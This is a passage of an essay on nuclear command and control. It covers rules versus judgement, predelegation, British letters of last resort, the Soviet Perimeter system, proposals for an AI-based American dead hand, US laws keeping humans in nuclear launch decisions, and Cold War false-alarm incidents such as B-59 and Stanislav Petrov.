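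The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer examined this kind of misfit in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), which defends rules as a way of dividing power among decision-makers. He summarised his account in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). For Schauer, a rule is a generalisation that people follow even in cases where it doesn't serve its purpose. A rule can cover both too much and too little. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and lets many reckless adults drive.

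A rule constrains officers only if they must follow it even when they have a better idea, so it will sometimes produce the wrong result. If the police could waive an age limit for any fifteen-year-old who seemed mature, for example, the limit would be only a rule of thumb.

Lawyers call the alternative to a fixed rule a standard. Schauer contrasts a police officer who must ticket drivers going over 55 miles an hour with one told only to "ensure safe driving". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court or official settles the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it. In economic terms, the choice depends on whether it takes fewer resources to work out what people ought to do before or after they act. Doing so in advance is usually worthwhile if the same situation comes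 up often, because it has to be done only once.

This reasoning would favour a standard for nuclear launch orders if only frequency mattered, since no US submarine has ever had to carry one out. But how much the crew and the Navy can each find out, and how quickly, matters more here. A crew has only minutes to act and an order that gives no reasons, so it has little chance of working out the right answer on the spot, whereas the Navy can spend years on the procedure.

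Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed the law should be. A rule can have many conditions. The Navy could add an exception to the aircraft rule for anything flying along a civilian air route, which would spare some airliners. But every exception takes time to check and may depend on data the ship doesn't have.

Fixed rules make different crews act alike in combat, and they are faster to apply than a full assessment. Officers who write them in peacetime are also less likely to be influenced by fear, or by the expectation of attack that can make a crew see one in ambiguous data. Strict rules, such as the Navy's authentication checks, also make orders harder to forge.

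However, an enemy can also exploit a fixed rule. An attacker who knows that ships never fire on aircraft in civilian air routes has good reason to fly along one. A commander's judgement is harder to predict, and an experienced officer may notice something odd about the aircraft.

### Who may make exceptions?

Schauer's best argument for rules is that they can lead to fewer mistakes over many decisions. A single case in which following a rule gives a terrible result doesn't show that people would do better without the rule. Officers who may depart from it whenever they see good reason will make some wise exceptions and some foolish ones, and they may underestimate how often they are wrong. Schauer asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that would produce six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that would produce ten.

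An officer may be right to do what he thinks best while the people who designed the procedure are also right to try to stop him. Schauer calls this the "asymmetry of authority". The officer is deciding one case, but the designers have to consider everyone who will ever be in his position, including those who are wrongly confident.

Schauer adds that designers should multiply the frequency of each kind of mistake by the harm it does, rather than only count mistakes. With the losses in the submarine example, a procedure that led to six wrongful launches would be much worse than one that led to ten delayed launches, because the total loss would be 600 rather than 10.

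Supporters of judgement can reply that nobody knows how often a rule will fail in unforeseen circumstances. Schauer accepts that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may go wrong in a situation nobody imagined. This problem is more serious in war than in traffic law because the enemy looks for such situations. The person on the spot may also have information that no rule-writer could have had, such as a last-minute reply from an airliner's pilot on an unexpected frequency.

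This is a good reason to let officers take new facts into account, but the same permission would let them act on facts they have misread. An officer who wrongly thinks he has heard a threat would have the same authority as one who has really heard the pilot. The case for giving officers this permission therefore depends on how often their exceptions are correct, which has to be settled by evidence rather than theory.

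A flawed rule can also fail everywhere at once, because every crew follows it, whereas officers using their own judgement tend to make different mistakes. Whether that variety helps depends on the type of error. If ten submarine crews each have an independent 1% chance of launching wrongly, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%. If they all follow a rule that has a 1% chance of causing a wrongful launch, the chance of any wrongful launch is only 1%, but all ten crews would launch together. If a single wrongful launch is enough to start a nuclear war, the shared rule looks safer. Variety does help against failures to fire, because it makes it much less likely that every crew will fail to carry out a valid order.

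Schauer finds a compromise in American law, where judges generally follow a rule unless they have a very strong reason not to, and take only a "peek" at whether such a reason exists. He offers this idea tentatively, because a judge arguably can't rule out a strong reason without examining everything. This problem is smaller for submarine crews, who have no time for more than a peek. Their check that an order makes sense in context is much like the peek Schauer describes.

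It also matters whether an exception narrows a rule or extends it. Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog to a restaurant despite a "no dogs" rule seems a smaller assertion of power than stretching the rule to keep out bears and pigs. Similarly, a captain who holds fire despite an order narrows the order, while one who fires without an order claims authority that nobody gave him. Schauer cautions that this ranking depends on which misuse of power is worse. For nuclear weapons, a threshold near 0.99 supports the Navy's practice of letting a crew's judgement stop a launch but never start one. When a ship is defending itself, the losses from wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are much closer, so there is less reason to let judgement work in only one direction.

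Rule-makers also need a way to make officers comply. They could punish every departure from a rule, but Schauer thinks people find it hard to punish someone whose disobedience turned out well. He suggests severe penalties only for departures that turn out badly, so that officers will disobey only when they are very sure. That might restrain a ship's captain, but it would be a weak threat in a nuclear war, after which there might be no court to impose the penalty. Armed forces therefore have to depend more on the other method he describes, teaching people to follow rules and promoting those who do.

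### How a default for silence affects an enemy

In the examples so far, the crew estimates the probability that firing is right but cannot change it. An enemy who knows the rule may change that probability, most obviously when the rule covers what to do if messages stop arriving.

If forces are forbidden to fire without a message, an enemy can prevent retaliation by jamming the link or killing the commander. Protecting the weapons better does not remove this weakness and may make the commander a more attractive target. If forces must fire when messages stop, killing the commander no longer prevents retaliation, but a broken radio could start a war.

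A crew ordered to fire when communications go silent could launch because of a broken radio. Suppose, for illustration, that in 10,000 patrols, equipment faults cut off communications 100 times and an attack on the country's leaders does so once. Only about 1% of silences would then result from an attack, far below any sensible threshold for launching nuclear weapons. If the threat to fire deters enemies from attacking the leadership, an even larger share of silences will be accidental, so the crew would be most likely to be wrong when the policy was working.

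Requiring a second, independent sign of attack reduces the risk. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Soviet system that did this, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked the link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Suppose that, in the example above, such sensors never missed an attack and gave a false alarm in one of every thousand radio faults. The share of apparent attacks that were real would rise from 1% to about 91%. That is still below the 99% the submarine crew needed, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to a person.

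North Korea has announced a default of this kind. Its 2022 nuclear law orders a strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the leader's command and control. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the clause as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike, an attack intended to kill the leadership. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that it greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication. Both are probably right, because the threat of a nuclear strike gives an enemy less reason to attack the leadership, but a mistaken report of an attack could also trigger that strike. The rule still depends on judgement, since somebody has to decide whether command is in danger. Han's *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) reports that North Korea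 has since written command-and-control protocols into its constitution.

Automatic launch may also make threats more believable, since fear of the consequences would not stop a computer from carrying them out. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. All three studies gave some evidence that nuclear threats were more credible or more effective when a machine would carry them out, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, though the members of parliament did not.

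These were threats in support of an invasion, not plans to retaliate after losing contact with the leadership, and answering a survey is very different from making a decision in a crisis. Still, the results suggest that governments could have a reason to adopt a dangerous default. Schwartz and Horowitz, who do not recommend these systems, point out that the fear of an accident may make such a threat more effective.

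The 2026 war in Iran tested a similar default for conventional weapons in practice. US and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran had prepared for this with a "mosaic" defence, in which scattered units can fight without central control. The National (2026) quotes the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that units were acting on "general instructions given to them in advance", and that bombing the capital had no effect on Iran's ability to fight. Robert Tollast, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, told the Financial Times's *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders had a good sense of what to do without orders, but still needed some means of communication.

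Problems appeared almost at once. Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, where one struck foreign workers' housing and injured a person, The Jerusalem Post reported. Oman had been an intermediary in Iran's nuclear talks with the United States. Araghchi said the attack "was not our choice" and that the government had already told its forces to be careful about their targets, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). According to the Soufan Center (2026), he explained the attack as a mistake by units that nobody could reach directly. His account is not conclusive, because he had an interest in blaming isolated units for an attack on a friendly country, but it fits the way Iran had organised its forces.

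The leadership still had some value as a target despite the default. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026) judges that the killing of senior leaders in 2025 and 2026 probably made it harder for Iranian forces to coordinate and respond. Iranian forces kept launching missiles and drones on instructions given in advance, but those instructions were a poor substitute for commanders who could choose targets together or call off an attack.

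## What should happen if the chain of command falls silent?

Iran prepared for the loss of its leaders by giving its units instructions in advance. Governments with nuclear weapons face the same problem with far more at stake, and they have used or considered four solutions. Their forces can hold fire until someone with authority gets through. Leaders can authorize subordinates in advance to fire, which is called predelegation. They can also leave sealed instructions for the crews, or build a machine that retaliates when nobody in charge is left.

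Peter Feaver, the political scientist who named the always/never problem, divides nuclear command systems by which half of the problem they favour. Under assertive control, political leaders keep tight control of the weapons and the authority to use them, which helps ensure that nobody ever fires without permission. Under delegative control, military officers hold usable weapons and may fire them in some circumstances without a new order, which makes it more likely that the weapons will always work when needed. Feaver expected governments to delegate more if a sudden attack could destroy their weapons and if they trusted their officers.

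A country can be assertive about authority and delegative about equipment. Before 1997, for example, US submarine crews had everything they needed to fire their missiles but were forbidden to do so without an order.

### Holding fire

The simplest rule is that forces without a valid order never launch. Since 1997, locked safes on US submarines have physically enforced it. The rule risks a failure to retaliate, and it gives an enemy a reason to attack the leadership first.

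That risk is smaller than it may seem, because silence need not last. If the president dies, authority passes to a successor, and the armed forces have several ways to transmit the successor's order. Cortino and Murphy describe one from the Cold War, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which the United States developed in 1961. If leaders could not send launch codes by other means, a transmitter on a long-range missile would broadcast them from the air. A hidden submarine can wait weeks for such an order, though missiles in silos might not survive that long.

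McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, gave the best argument for this rule in January 1961. He warned Kennedy that, under the arrangements inherited from Eisenhower, a subordinate commander who faced a large Soviet military action and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. A communications fault at either end would be enough to cut the commander off. Under predelegation, such a fault can remove the main restraint on a commander when he is most afraid.

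### Predelegation in the United States

Eisenhower had accepted this danger because he was more worried about a surprise attack. The National Security Council's *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy* (1956) stated that nuclear weapons would be used as the president authorised, and that he would decide any authorisation "given in advance". Advance authorisation started in air defence. Burr (2001), who edited the first publication of Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders, traces it to the mid-1950s, when the president approved rules for using nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. Time was short in air defence, and firing a nuclear weapon at a bomber was a much smaller step than attacking the Soviet Union.

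The authority then grew. Eisenhower approved general guidelines in May 1957, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff drafted detailed instructions for commanders in 1959. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that early drafts of the guidelines covered sea or air attacks on US territory that left too little time to consult the president. The final instructions also covered attacks on American forces abroad. After a nuclear attack on the United States itself, the Secretary of Defense or top commanders could order retaliation if they could not reach the president or his successors.

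The instructions to individual commands show how much the officers had to judge for themselves. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which went to the head of the bomber force, set two conditions. A nuclear attack on the United States had to have "in fact" occurred, as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs had to be impossible. Censors have removed the words that say what the commander could then do. Both conditions are factual, and the first required more than a radar warning, so the rule was much stricter than one that let a commander fire whenever he believed an attack was coming.

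The test was looser for attacks on forces abroad. According to the National Security Archive, the instructions referred to attacks made "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". An officer under fire would have had to judge the enemy's intention, and two officers could easily have disagreed. Eisenhower was confident that his commanders would keep discipline, but he watched the drafting closely so that nobody would read the instructions as "giving license" to use nuclear weapons.

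The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the commander to alert his manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Aircraft could still turn back if the president was found to be alive or the attack was smaller than it had seemed. Missiles launched from the submarines that joined the Atlantic Fleet from 1960 could not be recalled.

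Even a commander who conscientiously checked both conditions might have had few options for retaliation other than an enormous attack. The first unified US nuclear war plan, completed in 1960, called for a huge strike on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The National Security Archive considered the early versions of this plan inconsistent with any hope that careful instructions would help to avoid "doomsday".

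Bundy's warning did not end the policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that documents released in 1998 suggested Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson both continued it. Unnamed sources told the paper that some elements still existed, and the White House would not comment. Nobody outside the government knows whether any remain today. The official position is that only the president can authorise nuclear use, but that would still be true if a president had given authority in advance.

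Predelegation at least leaves a person to decide whether the conditions hold and whether retaliation still makes sense, but that person has lost contact with the people best placed to correct a mistake. It works only if the surviving commander can reach the forces. Since 1997 he would also need the submarines' unlocking codes, without which his authority would be useless.

### Britain's letters of last resort

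Britain has one missile submarine on patrol at any time, and its government could lose everyone in the chain of command in a single large attack. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) uses only information that was already public to describe how the government has prepared for this. Gower is a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear command policy at the Ministry of Defence.

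In Britain, only the prime minister can order a nuclear launch. In a crisis, he or she may nominate "Nuclear Deputies", who could take the decision if the prime minister died. Soon after taking office, each prime minister also writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, in case the deputies die too. The letter contains the final order for use after a devastating attack on the country, and only the sitting prime minister knows what is in it.

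A captain who believes that such an attack may have happened must complete what Gower calls a "most complex and exhaustive process" before opening the letter. The process has many stages, which are secret, and takes a considerable time. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one step is to check whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, but Gower does not mention it. Hennessy has also reported that the choices put to prime ministers include retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under an ally's command and leaving the decision to the captain's own judgement.

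The letters sensibly divide the decision to fire. The prime minister decides in advance whether retaliation would be justified despite the deaths it would cause, and the captain decides only whether Britain has been destroyed. The captain therefore doesn't have to choose whether millions of people should die for a country that may no longer exist. But the prime minister has to write without knowing who might attack, why, or whether anyone in Britain would survive, and may have been in office for only a few days.

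Another advantage of the letters is that, because they are secret, an enemy cannot rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation. Gower therefore argues that they deter an attack whatever they contain. A prime minister who thinks revenge would be pointless can write "do not fire" without weakening deterrence, as long as nobody finds out. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary who had been one of the nuclear deputies, said in a 2008 BBC programme that he would not have retaliated. By then he had long been out of office, and his answer could no longer encourage anyone to attack.

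The British system relies heavily on the crew. Because a captain may have to act when no message can reach him, British submarines have no permissive action links, and Gower infers that they sail with all the information needed for a launch. Procedure and the number of people involved protect against an unauthorised launch, much as they did on American submarines before 1997. When an order arrives from London, for example, two officers other than the captain authenticate it.

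Britain accepts a greater risk that a crew will fire wrongly to reduce the risk that it will fail to fire. A crew seems unlikely to mistake a communications fault for the end of the country, since the checks are slow and the submarine has no reason to hurry. British missiles have no targets set in peacetime, and the submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire. Gower reports that in more than fifty years the communications network never failed to deliver a test firing message when required. Long silences should therefore be rare in peacetime, although nobody has tested the network after a nuclear attack.

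Gower's account is also relevant to the dispute in *Crimson Tide*. He writes that a submarine may not receive a cancellation before it fires unless the launch order sets a time well in the future. Officials would therefore advise a prime minister who had doubts to delay the order until the last safe moment rather than rely on a second message to cancel it. People in London, who have more information, would then deal with any doubts, not the submarine's crew.

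Britain previously used predelegation. Before its submarines took over the nuclear role in the late 1960s, the head of the Royal Air Force's bomber force could authorise a launch as a last resort. The letters moved that decision from the military to an elected politician.

### What Perimeter was, and what it was not

The Soviet Union's solution was Perimeter, which used sensors and automatic equipment to check almost the same two conditions that Eisenhower had set for his bomber commander. If both were met, the officers in the bunker who received launch authority could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below. The American emergency rockets worked similarly, but the decision to use them did not depend on an automatic check.

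Most of what is known about Perimeter comes from people who worked on it. Bruce Blair brought it to public attention in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped develop it, later described it in detail. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) drew on interviews and papers kept by a Soviet official. By these accounts, a command rocket transmitted an order that launched a long-range missile in a test in November 1984, and the Soviet military put the system into service early in 1985. In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was in service.

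Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, the original "Dead Hand", but Hoffman reports that the leadership rejected it. Popular accounts nevertheless describe a machine that can destroy the world with no human involvement. There is no good public evidence that Russia has built a fully automatic system since, that Perimeter is switched on all the time, or that it now uses AI. Perimeter's reputation still has political effects. When the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel in the summer of 2025, Donald Trump replied that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

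Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safety measure. Without it, a leader who received an uncertain warning would have minutes to launch or risk losing the chance. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to see whether the warning was true, knowing that retaliation would follow if it was. This argument is serious because it addresses the pressure that makes launching on warning so dangerous. It also explains why the Soviet Union could have wanted the system while keeping it secret, because Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders even if it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it.

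The argument depends on the officers in the bunker being able to refuse. If they would have launched automatically once the lights on their panel came on, the sensor readings would have determined the launch despite the officers' presence. Nobody knows what they would have done. They would have been cut off from their superiors, under orders to act, and with little information except what the system gave them.

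### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 the US nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American counterpart in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were cutting the time a president would have to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order, so an enemy might destroy the leadership before the order went out. They suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system, with "predetermined response decisions", that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces by itself.

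In their design the president would still choose the response, but earlier, so the system resembles a British letter opened by a machine. A British captain decides whether the conditions for opening the letter have been met, and he takes his time and can look for other explanations. The proposed system would automate that decision. It would be valuable mainly because it was quick, and any error in its sensors or software would lead straight to a launch.

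Luke O'Brien opposed the proposal in the same magazine, writing that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and wanted the armed forces to use AI widely, also rejected the idea within weeks, saying that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause".

Lowther and McGiffin were right that a president might have very little time, and that a plan which depends on one person surviving and deciding in minutes is fragile. But their remedy goes further than the problem requires. Submarines at sea would survive the attack they describe, so retaliation does not have to be immediate, but no one with the authority and the codes to order it would be left alive. Better protection for the president's successors, or predelegation to a commander in an aircraft, would fill that gap and still leave a human to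 notice that an apparent attack was a fault. AI that learns from examples would also have no real nuclear attacks to train on, so its designers would have to rely on simulations.

Automatic retaliation has one advantage over the other three solutions as a deterrent, because nobody can lose their nerve and fail to fire. But it is also the only one that leaves nobody able to reconsider, and this drawback outweighs the advantage because the firing threshold is near 0.99 and submarines can wait.

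### What the rules on AI forbid

Governments have begun to rule out the most extreme form of automation. Britain, France and the United States committed in 2022 to keeping human control over nuclear launch decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to support such control, the first time China's leader had joined the United States in doing so. Their agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty. It did not define human control, provide a way to check compliance, or mention early warning or the choice of targets.

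Congress adopted its own policy the following month, in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Validation covers the kind of check a submarine crew makes on a launch order. The principle of human action matters because it applies to the people who execute the order as well as to the president.

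The same section encourages other uses of AI, which in Congress's view could strengthen the security of communications and early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, with less risk of collateral damage. In its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode welcomed the law for ensuring that final authorisation stays "firmly under human control". That overstates the law's force, because the section sets out what policy should be but contains no explicit ban or penalty.

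Some members of Congress had wanted to ban autonomous nuclear launches since 2023. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises a House bill from that period, which would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". The bill's scope would have depended on what that phrase meant.

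In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a simpler prohibition in its draft of the annual defence bill, as part of a wider set of rules on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would bar AI and autonomous technology from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed on 2 June, would forbid the Pentagon to let AI choose nuclear targets or carry out a nuclear launch or detonation. The committee left the ban on choosing targets out of its draft.

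| Measure | Launch by AI | Choice of nuclear targets by AI | AI in early warning | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Rejected in principle | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Political commitment |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act | Contrary to policy | No specific limit | Encouraged, if safeguards hold | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| Senate committee text, June 2026 | Decision to launch banned | No ban | No ban | Binding if enacted |
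| Gillibrand bill, June 2026 | Execution of a launch banned | Banned | Allowed, with conditions | Binding if enacted |

The difference in wording between the two launch bans could matter for a dead hand. Supporters of the system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed could argue that the president had made the decision in advance and the machine was only carrying it out. The committee's text might allow that argument, though a court or a Pentagon lawyer could well answer that detecting the attack and triggering the response is itself a decision to launch. Gillibrand's text rules out the argument by covering execution. Neither ban clearly covers a system like Perimeter, in which a machine would determine that the leadership was dead and pass authority to officers, who would then decide whether to launch.

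Leaving out the targeting ban could also weaken human control. A president under attack would choose from options that planners had prepared long before, with no time to examine each target. If AI had selected those targets, the president's approval would provide little human control. But software may help planners find a smaller set of targets or avoid a city, the benefit Congress had in mind in 2024. Gillibrand's bill doesn't clearly distinguish such help from target selection, because another section allows AI to support "analysis, prioritization, recommendations". The bill also lists nuclear target selection among the uses that a senior official could approve after testing, even though it bans that use outright elsewhere.

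Congress still had to reconcile the committee's text with a bill that the House passed in July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated version on 8 December and did not mention the launch ban in its announcement.

All four measures leave AI in early warning largely unregulated. Gillibrand's bill comes closest to regulating it, since its definition of a "high-consequence" use includes anything relating to nuclear command, control and communications. Such uses could require realistic testing, written approval from a very senior official and notice to Congress. The 2022 US promise to keep a human in the loop went further, because it also covered the information that reaches the president. A ban on launch by AI protects against a machine that fires by itself, but it does much less to help a president who has a few minutes to decide and whose only evidence of an attack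 is a computer's assessment.

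## What did people do with false or ambiguous nuclear warnings?

Several times since 1962, officers have received signals that looked like the start of a nuclear war. Nobody fired a nuclear weapon in response, and many writers have concluded that human judgement saved the world. Whether it did depends on what the rules required those officers to do, and on what else would have prevented a launch if they had judged differently.

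### The submarine B-59, October 1962

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic coast for Cuba. The US Navy did not know that each carried one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft tracking one of the submarines, B-59, dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal it to surface.

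Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but it is unclear whether the explanation reached the submarines. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, writes that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, had received it by radio. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders said they never received it. Savitsky could not contact Moscow, the submarine's batteries were nearly flat, and men were fainting in temperatures of 45 to 50°C.

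The written instructions allowed a captain to use conventional weapons if the head of the navy ordered it or if his submarine came under armed attack. Arkhipov quoted them in a 1997 talk (*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*). He had been chief of staff of the submarine brigade and was aboard B-59 during the crisis.

Sources disagree about the rule for using the nuclear torpedo. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi wrote that only a special order from the defence minister could release it, and Drent finds this more credible than a looser version in an American book. But Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, remembered a vice-admiral giving spoken instructions. Stricker quotes him in *Cuban Missile Crisis* as saying that captains were to fire if an attack made a hole in the hull, above or below the water, or if Moscow ordered it. The vice-admiral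 suggested that they "use the nuclear weapons first" and work out what to do afterwards.

There are two main versions of what Savitsky did. One comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. He says that while B-59 was still submerged, an unusually strong explosion made the crew think the end had come. In his account, Savitsky shouted that war might already have started and told the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, controlled his temper and decided to surface.

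Ketov placed the incident after B-59 had surfaced in the dark among American warships. In his version, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarises, Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so the captain could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

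The evidence for both versions is weak. Ketov was on a different submarine, and Orlov did not see what happened on the tower. The commanders tried to keep the story quiet for almost forty years, and Savitsky was dead by the time Arkhipov gave his talk. Arkhipov left out his own part and said only that American searchlights had blinded the captain, who could not give orders until he could see that an aircraft was firing past the submarine. Drent doubts there was any gunfire, because the Navy's Tracker aircraft carried no machine guns, though Arkhipov also counted four patrol planes of another type. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that the other commanders did not believe Savitsky had ordered the torpedo readied.

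Savitsky probably called for the torpedo in anger or panic, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him, but nobody can say how close Savitsky came to firing it. Orlov describes a consultation but no vote, whereas in a popular version, which Arms Control Wonk (2010) repeats, three officers voted on whether to fire and only Arkhipov voted no.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

In the US warning system, satellites detected the heat of a missile's rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Four command posts assessed the data, including Strategic Air Command and NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command.

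*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes what duty officers had to do when a warning appeared. They first held a "missile display conference" to compare data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people and could order steps to protect the forces. The president would join only at the third stage, a "missile attack conference", and nobody had ever called one.

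On 9 November 1979, exercise data that looked like a mass attack entered NORAD's computer and led to a threat assessment conference. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a warning call in the night and did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive dates the call to this alarm, though the hour would also fit the next alarm. Declassified documents in the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* show that Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors.

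The senators investigated the alarms of June 1980 much more thoroughly. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, so he sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens began to show missiles from submarines.

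Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any plausible plan of attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The routine for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

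On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers traced the problem to one bad chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to twos.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Their evidence is the best for any Cold War case, because Hart and committee staff visited the command posts and questioned officials within months. But they depended on the Air Force for most of their information, and part of what they found is classified. Borja (2019) writes in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* that the military also prepared land-based missiles for launch on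 3 June. The senators' published account does not mention this.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported a missile coming from the United States, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest grade of reliability. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the control centre near Moscow.

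Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says his duty was to verify the warning and pass his assessment to his superiors, who reported to the General Staff.

Petrov checked the readings from other satellites, which agreed with the first. Bad weather ruled out a visual check, and Russia Matters recounts that ground radars showed no sign of an attack. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and would not come from a single base. He had also spent weeks debugging the main computer, and he doubted it could properly give the warning its highest grade in those conditions. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches.

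Most of this comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later, because the incident stayed secret until the 1990s. His report may not have determined what his superiors knew. Chatham House notes that Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, thought the warnings might have gone to the General Staff automatically.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also doubts that Petrov's decision alone prevented a war. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he writes that at least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm and that one of them would certainly have recognised it as false. Even if none had, the General Staff would at most have sent a preliminary command, which prepares the system for a launch order. Missiles would have been launched only if sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig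 still considers Petrov's actions commendable. He may be too certain about what frightened officers would have done in a few minutes, but the requirement for actual explosions was a separate safeguard that did not depend on them.

Petrov's estimate of even odds makes his report more surprising. An officer who thinks a warning is as likely to be true as false could report those odds and let his superiors decide. Petrov instead called it a false alarm, which risked delaying their response by several minutes if the missiles were real. The risk was reasonable if Podvig is right that the Soviet Union intended to wait for explosions before launching, because the delay would then have mattered little. An even chance of attack was also far below any sensible threshold for launching.

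### The disputed order on Okinawa

In March 2015, the Japanese news agency Kyodo published Masakatsu Ota's story *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*. Its main source, former missile mechanic John Bordne, said that on 28 October 1962 a major on Okinawa had mistakenly ordered crews to launch their nuclear cruise missiles.

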